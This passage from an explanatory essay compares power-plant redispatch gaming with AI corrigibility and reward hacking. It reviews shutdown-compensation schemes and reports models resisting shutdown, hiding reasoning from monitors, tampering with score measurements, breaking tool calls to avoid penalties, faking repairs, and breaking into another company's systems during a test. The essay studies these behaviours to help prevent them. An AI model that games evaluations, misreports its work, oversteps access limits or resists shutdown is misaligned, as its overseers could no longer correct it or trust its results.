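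The idea of making an agent indifferent to a correction goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). In its scenario, a person is ready to detonate explosives that would destroy an AI if it turned against people. The AI would normally have to take control of the explosives before turning against them. If it valued its own destruction exactly as much as success, it would skip this step because a simpler plan is less likely to fail, and the explosives would still work. People could make this adjustment without understanding the AI's goals, because it uses the AI's own valuation.

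Soares and colleagues apply this to the button. Their payment is

payment = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected value if somebody does

Both values depend on what the agent has already done, so the compensation changes with its actions. In the example, the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10.

The formula also gives the same payments as cost-based redispatch, which is meant to leave a plant's profit unchanged. The coal plant in the first example would have earned €6,000 by following its schedule, and €14,000 if it had produced less without paying the operator. The formula gives 6,000 − 14,000 = −€8,000, which matches the €8,000 the plant pays the operator. Gas plant B would have earned nothing without redispatch, and would have lost €18,000 on fuel if it had helped for free. The formula gives it 0 − (−18,000) = €18,000. Neither Armstrong nor Soares and colleagues discuss electricity,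 so the comparison is only an analogy, but it helps to explain where compensation goes wrong.

### Whose estimate counts?

An agent's incentive to resist correction depends on what it expects to lose, even if that expectation is mistaken. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) therefore argue that compensation must be calculated from the agent's own beliefs. If continuing is really worth 10 but the agent expects 15, compensation of 10 leaves it with a motive to resist. Batteries cause the same difficulty in redispatch. A regulator can estimate a coal plant's costs from fuel prices, but battery owners give up a future profit that only they can estimate.

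Asking the agent how much reward it expects to lose also gives it a reason to exaggerate. If it expects a reward of 10 but reports 15, it receives 5 more than it loses and has a motive to provoke a shutdown. A wind farm likewise gains from curtailment after exaggerating its forecast. Developers would have to read the estimate from the agent's internals, without giving it a reason to distort what they find there.

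A correct estimate can also become outdated. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is initially indifferent to being shut down and then wins the lottery. Continuing is now worth more than the old payment, so the agent resists shutdown. After a loss, it would rather have the payment. Their formula therefore recalculates the payment. An owner whose boiler fails after the auction is like the agent after a loss, because redispatch would preserve a profit that the plant can no longer earn by running.

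The calculation must also include everything the agent could gain by avoiding the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this with agents that infer people's goals from their instructions. Such an agent may accept a shutdown without compensation, because the request is evidence that it should stop. But in Carey's game there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the agent's goal. Half of the faulty agents then ignore the request and cause a loss of 50. This contributes −2.5 to the average result, which outweighs anything people can gain from the game.

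Hard-coding the agent to obey the button raises the achievable average to 0.9, but a faulty agent can still take a route that avoids it. Carey therefore adds a reward equal to what the agent would get by continuing from the point where people can stop it. The agent then goes to the button and obeys if the detour yields slightly less reward than the direct route. If the detour yields slightly more, perhaps because the agent can reuse the button's hardware, the agent stays away and people lose on average again.

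Basing the payment on the value of avoiding shutdown would close this gap, but the agent would then be exactly indifferent to shutdown and have no basis for choosing whether to avoid it. Developers could tell it to follow human instructions whenever two options are equally good. Carey replies that the agent would then defer to people whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of making it autonomous.

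### Planning as if nobody will press the button

Soares and colleagues prove that, with the recalculated payment, the agent obeys the button and won't give up any utility to change the chance that somebody presses it. Until somebody presses the button, the agent acts exactly as if nobody ever will, which causes much of the trouble with this method.

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and including an off switch lowers its utility by 0.1. Without the switch, the machines would keep running after a shutdown and do damage worth 1,000. The formula adds both that 1,000 and the 0.1 saved to the agent's compensation, so the agent leaves out the switch. *Corrigibility* treats this as the hardest defect to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself. *Human Control* (2023) likewise finds that utility indifference works only if people keep the ability to shut down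 the agent and its helpers, which the method doesn't ensure.

Cost-based redispatch has a similar weakness, because it still rewards investors for building cheap plants behind a bottleneck. Full compensation removes the profit from causing a correction, but it also removes the reason to make corrections cheaper or less frequent.

The agent can also increase its compensation by choosing when it is corrected. Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a shutdown rises to 10, and the formula gives the agent 10 after tails as well. An agent that can't build the arm might commit to doing something destructive whenever it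 is unlucky, so that people press the button for it. NESO's accuracy scores for wind farms have a related gap, because they leave out forecast errors when the operator curtails the farm.

*Corrigibility* suggests that counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem by asking how the same coin would have landed if nobody had pressed the button. After tails, the answer is still tails. To address the helper problem, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a penalty to the compensation. It concludes that the agent would then avoid building helpers that people can't shut down, but only if three formal conditions hold, the environment is favourable and suitable physical safeguards are in place. These qualifications matter because the button is supposed to help when other parts of the design have failed.

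The agent might delete the compensation term from its own program, because exact indifference gives it no reason to protect the term. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it would neither gain nor lose by the deletion. They suggest letting it keep a tiny share of the value of its new goal, which would give it a reason to preserve the arrangement.

### Learning nothing from an interruption

Developers can sometimes avoid calculating a payment by changing what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a worker shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors although its owner prefers the outdoor work.

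Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning how best to act when it isn't interrupted. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how its algorithm updates its estimates. Suppose the robot reaches a position from which it could earn 10, but a worker stops it half the time and it earns 0. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, so it estimates that the position is worth 10. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, including a forced stop, so it estimates 5. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it instead uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

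This is much like compensation. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) roughly summarises the method as updating the agent as if it had received exactly the reward it expected.

The guarantee holds only if the agent gets past the interruption often enough to learn what happens afterward, so the probability of a forced stop can approach certainty only gradually. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which includes a test where an agent can disable its off switch, classifies both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, so the guarantee for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to these models.

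Orseau and Armstrong also leave open the case of a robot that somebody switches off at 2 am every night. The robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that assumes it won't be interrupted again won't prepare for the shutdown.

### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its goal from people may be able to influence what they teach it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. In the paper's example, a child lets a parent choose between two careers for it. Becoming a banker earns a reward of 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks her. Even with a penalty of 1 for asking her, the child gets 9 instead of 1.

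The agent may also avoid asking its parents which career to pursue. In a simulation, it knew that both parents would say "doctor", but its goal remained an even mixture of banker and doctor until it asked. It went for the banker's money without asking, which scored 4.9 by the mixed goal and −0.1 by the correct one. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9 by the correct goal.

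Compensation can stop some manipulation of this kind. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns reward for serving drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot gives everybody a wristband, which earns it an average of 0.99 per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. Like a power plant in the inc-dec game, it makes a bad first decision to earn more from the second. The remedy subtracts the reward expected for serving drinks when the robot moves to the bar, so the extra wristbands earn it nothing.

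Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on something the agent can't affect, such as the instructions people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own instructions, but doing so doesn't change what people would have written. The disadvantage is that developers must settle a great deal in advance. They conclude that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable.

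### Shutdown without an exact payment

Some newer proposals try to avoid having to balance the compensation. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) accepts overcompensation and makes shutdown the agent's goal. If the agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off instead of causing harm. The obvious objection is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down, which the paper treats as less serious than Soares and colleagues do. The agent also has to do useful work before it shuts down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that loses reward in every state except shutdown, so it shuts down at the first opportunity without doing any work.

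Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a long time and a short time. Cullen and colleagues tested this on agents that collected coins in small simulated worlds and could press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to choose between the lengths almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such agents can perform much worse than ordinary ones. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that chooses at random collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Some of this loss is intended, because an agent could also prolong the game by preventing a shutdown. But the training would also discourage an agent from taking extra time when its owner would be happy to wait.

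Hudson (2025) tries to avoid this loss in *Corrigibility Transformation*. Suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 to an agent if it refuses any shutdown request and 5 if it accepts them, while disabling the request signal on the way is worth 9. Hudson's method rewards each route as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, say 0.1, if the agent agrees to accept requests. Taking the direct route and accepting requests is then worth 10.1, more than any other option. The agent receives the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

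The method also requires the agent to consider only its immediate reward, so that it doesn't avoid shutdown to collect more reward later. It doesn't discourage the agent from disabling the signal if the agent can do so without losing any reward. The method worked in small simulated worlds. A version that Hudson wrote into language models' prompts greatly reduced how often the models hid their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

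Whether developers should accept a loss of performance depends partly on how often real systems resist shutdown. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the models were told to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

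That result suggests some models misunderstood what they were supposed to do, in which case a clearer instruction would help and a payment would not. But misunderstanding may not explain every refusal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and lets the agents verify the requests, found that some agents gave putting the task first as a reason for continuing.

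## How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

Compensation for shutdown is still mostly theoretical, but developers already grade and correct AI models on a large scale, and some models have learned to exploit the grading. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

Most reward hacking, such as a coding model cheating on its tests, succeeds only if nobody corrects it, whereas a northern power plant in the inc-dec game profits because the operator corrects its schedule. The comparison is closest where a model gains from the grading, review or repair itself, and developers and evaluators have reported several such cases since 2025.

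### Anticipating the grader

An owner in the Scottish Highlands can predict when the operator will need a correction, and a model can similarly learn what its grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards affect its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, while in the other set these preferences were reversed. If one copy then used the style in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points.

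They applied this test to model versions saved during a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preference between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where finishing the task meant breaking a promise, the late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. The method also gave a plausible result for a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

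This is good evidence that training can teach a model to anticipate its grader, but following a grader's preferences is different from provoking a correction, so the comparison with redispatch holds only for anticipation so far. Anticipation already complicates measurement. OpenAI notes that awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and NESO has a similar problem when it scores wind forecasts only in half-hours without a correction.

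### Choosing what gets counted

A wind farm supplies the baseline for its own payment. Similarly, when a language model revises its own work, its first answer is the baseline. Some of the small models described earlier learned to make their first answers worse, which exploits the baseline in the same way a wind farm can.

A commercial coding model learned a related trick, influencing which of its results counted. Cursor trains the model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward for failing.

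Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while an attempt with a broken command is discarded and worth 0. Breaking the command is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The paper mill in Maine benefited from a similar exclusion, because the days on which the operator accepted its offers didn't count towards its baseline. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as failures.

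Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This was harder to fix, since a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

In the payment formula r × (B − q), a participant can also falsify *q*, the measured result. Power plants normally can't access the operator's meter, but AI models can sometimes access the measurement used to score them. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes a test by the independent evaluator METR in which o3 was supposed to speed up a calculation but instead altered the time measurement that determined its score. METR found attempted reward hacking in 1–2% of o3's runs across two sets of tasks. On other speed-up tasks, Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to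 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

### Getting paid for a repair

Training that rewards a model for fixing its own mistakes has produced the closest match to the inc-dec game. Abbasloo and Cheng checked their own models for this behavior and found that first answers had not become worse. The final answer copied the one in the objection 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, and about 40% of the time when it also rewarded the final answer and a correct judgment of the objection.

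These checks can't detect a model that refuses a correction it should accept. When Qwen3-8B was wrong and its challenger was right, the base version ended with the right answer 84.1% of the time, and the trained version 53.3%. Overall accuracy still rose, because the trained model was much better at defending its correct answers. A developer who wants a model to accept correction should therefore measure how often it accepts valid corrections as well as its overall accuracy.

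In *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents have to repair failures in computer systems, and automatic checks decide whether they succeeded. Another model reads the record of each attempt and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In attempts that score at least 0.85, the agent typically tries to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for example by restoring a service temporarily instead of fixing the cause. Enron's "Death Star" similarly earned money for congestion relief that existed only in the grid operator's records.

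The agents in *Incident-Arena* did not cause the failures they were repairing. Nobody appears to have reported an agent in ordinary use that broke something to earn a reward for fixing it. A company would create an incentive to do this if it rewarded agents for every incident they resolved but ignored the incidents they prevented.

### Who has to act?

A grid operator has to relieve an overloaded line, and NESO can't shut down the grid in Scotland to avoid the problem, so an indispensable plant can charge almost anything for its help. AI developers are rarely in that position, because they can discard a bad answer or switch a model off. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then stopped all training and use of the research model involved and of models derived from it.

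There is no evidence yet of a model benefiting because its overseer could not do without it. Companies might eventually create that kind of dependence by giving a model work that no person or other model can take over, but this is speculation.

In the Hugging Face case, the agents were the ones with no good option. The test had 898 tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of them, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. If a task is impossible and graded only pass or fail, an agent can pass only by cheating. That problem has little to do with local market power, and developers can reduce it by removing impossible tasks.

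### One patch after another

JPMorgan found new strategies each time California repaired its payment rules, and AI developers describe much the same problem. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get past its fixes as tasks become more complex and models more capable. Its review after the Hugging Face incident found that an agent supposed to recreate a software library had instead copied the hidden original. Training had rewarded the copy, which reinforced the behaviour.

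Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested how models behave when a patch works, using a programming environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answers, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui attributes this to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

If that is right, the models behave worse than JPMorgan in one respect. JPMorgan paused its plants' original strategy when it became unprofitable. The models kept looking for answers that weren't there, because once training ends, a model does not learn from its failures unless somebody trains it further. Removing the reward for an exploit is therefore not enough for AI, because the agent also has to train under the new rule.

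*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with rewards, distinguishes patches from redesigns. Its example model earned points for correct answers and separate points for desirable behaviours. At one stage, total reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and three desirable behaviours earn 0.4 each. A wrong answer that displays all three then earns 1.2, more than a correct answer with none. The guide argues that changing the reward weights only moves the problem elsewhere, and recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct.

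This resembles Ontario's decision to abolish its congestion credits rather than repair them again. But the outcome now depends entirely on the test of correctness, and the hacks Shetty and Jain found had passed such tests.

### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that patching can never eliminate reward hacking. They compare an AI agent to a worker with an incomplete contract, who neglects whatever the employer cares about but the contract leaves out. The day-ahead electricity auction is incomplete in this sense because it ignores location within a zone.

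In their model, a task has *N* qualities that matter, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all *N*. Let *w* be a quality's true importance, *r* the reward for it, and λ the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the developers' real goal. The agent then gives each quality the weight

λ × r + (1 − λ) × w if the evaluation covers it

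(1 − λ) × w if it doesn't

Suppose a program should be fast and easy to maintain, the two qualities matter equally, and the evaluation measures only speed. Let *w* and *r* both be 1, and let each quality grow with the square root of the effort spent on it.

| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on maintainability | Loss of total quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
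| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

Wang and Huang prove that some loss is unavoidable whenever λ is above zero and the evaluation leaves something out. The example shows that this loss can be small. They also define hacking broadly, including ordinary neglect as well as stolen answers and faked repairs.

One of the proof's starting assumptions, all of which are presented as undeniable, is that an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the quality it measures. The proof then treats some qualities as earning no reward at all, which does not follow. A single score that added up speed and maintainability with the right weights would have only one dimension, yet an agent that maximised it would divide its effort correctly. A nodal price is also a single number, and it reflects every line limit that the auction accounts for. But somebody has to observe maintainability before it can enter the score. The conclusion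 is therefore probably right for most complex work, but the reason is that evaluators can't observe some qualities, rather than that a score has too few dimensions.

A second result is that the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools an agent has, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with another. If a fifth of all pairs interact and evaluators write one check per tool, an agent with 10 tools has 19 things to check, and the evaluators cover 53% of them. With 100 tools there are 1,090, and they cover 9%. This calculation overstates the danger if most combinations are harmless, but it's a good argument against giving an agent new tools without new checks.

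### Would a stronger agent attack the evaluation?

Wang and Huang also conjecture that agents above some level of capability will start to degrade the evaluation itself. Suppose *e* hours of honest work earn an agent 10√e points, while each hour spent making its work harder to evaluate earns 1 point. An extra hour of honest work earns more than 1 point until the agent has done 25 hours of it. An agent that can work for 16 hours therefore spends them all on honest work, but one that can work for 36 spends 11 of them making its work harder to evaluate. If this degrades the evaluation enough, the developers get a worse result from the stronger agent, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

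They don't claim to have proved this. It assumes that an evaluation's coverage never increases as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent's work becomes more complex. But evaluators can use better models too. *Incident-Arena*, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its judge.

The argument also assumes that the first bit of honest effort is always extremely valuable, which is false for an impossible task. Honest work on such a task earns nothing, so even an agent with one hour would spend it exploiting the evaluator. This fits the recent evidence better than a fixed threshold does, since both Gui and OpenAI found that cheating was concentrated on tasks the models could not solve. The incentive to cheat may depend on how hard the task is for the agent. A more capable model would find fewer tasks impossible and so have less reason to cheat, but it would also be better at cheating.

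Training may matter as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models from DeepSeek on the same tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one family of models. It also warns that published cases of reward hacking don't separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training, so they can't yet confirm a capability threshold.

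### Borrowing from the courts

If every evaluation has gaps, developers could build institutions that keep finding them. Some researchers propose something like a legal system. An agent that considers a task impossible could appeal, with evidence that a separate judge can check. The grader would record past hacks and write new tests based on them. After each task, the agent would be asked to confess any cheating, and a more thorough judge would review disagreements and a random sample of everything else.

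The proposal to reward confession has its own version of the inc-dec game. If the reward for confessing also reinforced the earlier cheating, the agent would learn to cheat so that it could confess. Supporters of the proposal would therefore keep the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the earlier behavior, as SCoRe does with a model's first and second answers.

Appeals are harder to protect. The agent would have to state its chance of winning and would lose reward equal to the squared error of that forecast. If 30% of such appeals succeed, an agent that says 30% loses 0.21 on average and one that says 90% loses 0.57, so the agent does best to forecast honestly. But a successful appeal also cancels a failure. Suppose cancelling the failure is worth 1 and this reward is credited to the decision to appeal. An agent with a 5% chance of winning then gains 0.05 on average from the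 appeal and loses only 0.0475 through its forecast, so it benefits from appealing even when the case is nearly hopeless. Developers would need to penalize rejected appeals, as many courts do.

The structure also depends on the final judge usually being right, and on the agent, the grader and the judge not sharing blind spots. People can settle only a few cases themselves. An imperfect institution can still be useful, though. Ontario's Market Surveillance Panel helped end many of the worst abuses of congestion credits years before the province abolished the credits.

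### Changing the agent instead of the rules

A regulator can pay a company, fine it or redesign its market. AI developers can also retrain the agent, run the same situation thousands of times and examine the network's internal activity, whereas FERC has to infer a trader's state of mind from emails and bids. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score its answers, then studied whether auditors could uncover its hidden objective. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of a model's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

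These powers make deterrence less important. South Humber Bank's owner paid its penalty years after it began to overcharge, while a developer who detects an exploit during training can penalise it immediately. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only what the model believes the grader rewards. Developers who retrain a model therefore still need a better reward, because further training on the old one can teach the same exploit again.

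### Oversight without compensation

Most corrections of AI systems, such as a user rejecting an answer or a monitor blocking an action, give the system nothing equivalent to a redispatch payment, so it usually has no direct reason to provoke a correction. The full inc-dec game is a concern mainly for training that rewards improvement and for proposals to compensate an agent for being shut down.

Composer's broken commands show that withholding reward isn't enough to remove the incentive to exploit a correction. The commands received zero reward, but zero was better than the expected penalty for failing. An agent that expects to fail can therefore benefit from a correction that only cancels the bad result. Developers have to compare what the agent gets with a correction and without one, just as a power plant's incentive depends more on the difference between *P* and *R* than on either price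 alone.

### Harm without a price

Ofgem could estimate South Humber Bank's excess gain in pounds and base a payment on it, but nobody can do the same for a coding model that passes a test without solving the problem. Developers count hacks instead, and the counts aren't comparable. The 1–2% for o3 includes failed attempts across a broad range of tasks, while Shetty and Jain's "up to 30%" refers to hacks on speed-up tasks that passed the correctness tests. Neither number measures how much damage the same behaviour would do in use.

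The formulas for fines don't transfer well, because a developer can choose a penalty in units of reward but has no market price to show whether it matches the harm. The electricity cases still offer a warning about the choice of measure. Redispatch volume can rise while customers pay less, just as a model's reward can rise while its accuracy falls. In both cases, somebody has to measure the result people care about separately from the payment or reward.

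### Exploiting rules without knowing them

Enron's lawyers could explain its strategies in a memo, but a trained model may have no comparable understanding of what it is exploiting. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could learn to skip difficult tests without reasoning about the grader. The agents that controlled the nine electrical loads had no map of the grid either. Even the owner of South Humber Bank said it hadn't known why the operator kept turning its plant down.

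Other models do appear to reason about the rules, and *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that this has become more common. Their reasoning can also be wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents given impossible tasks in the Hugging Face incident tried hard to influence a scorer whose workings they had misunderstood.

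A warning or threatened penalty can restrain a model only if the model connects it with its own behaviour. Changing the reward and retraining can work on a simple habit as well as on a deliberate strategy. But a model with mistaken beliefs may attack a grader even when it would gain nothing by it, so developers still need to keep the grader and its records out of the model's reach, even if the reward is well designed.
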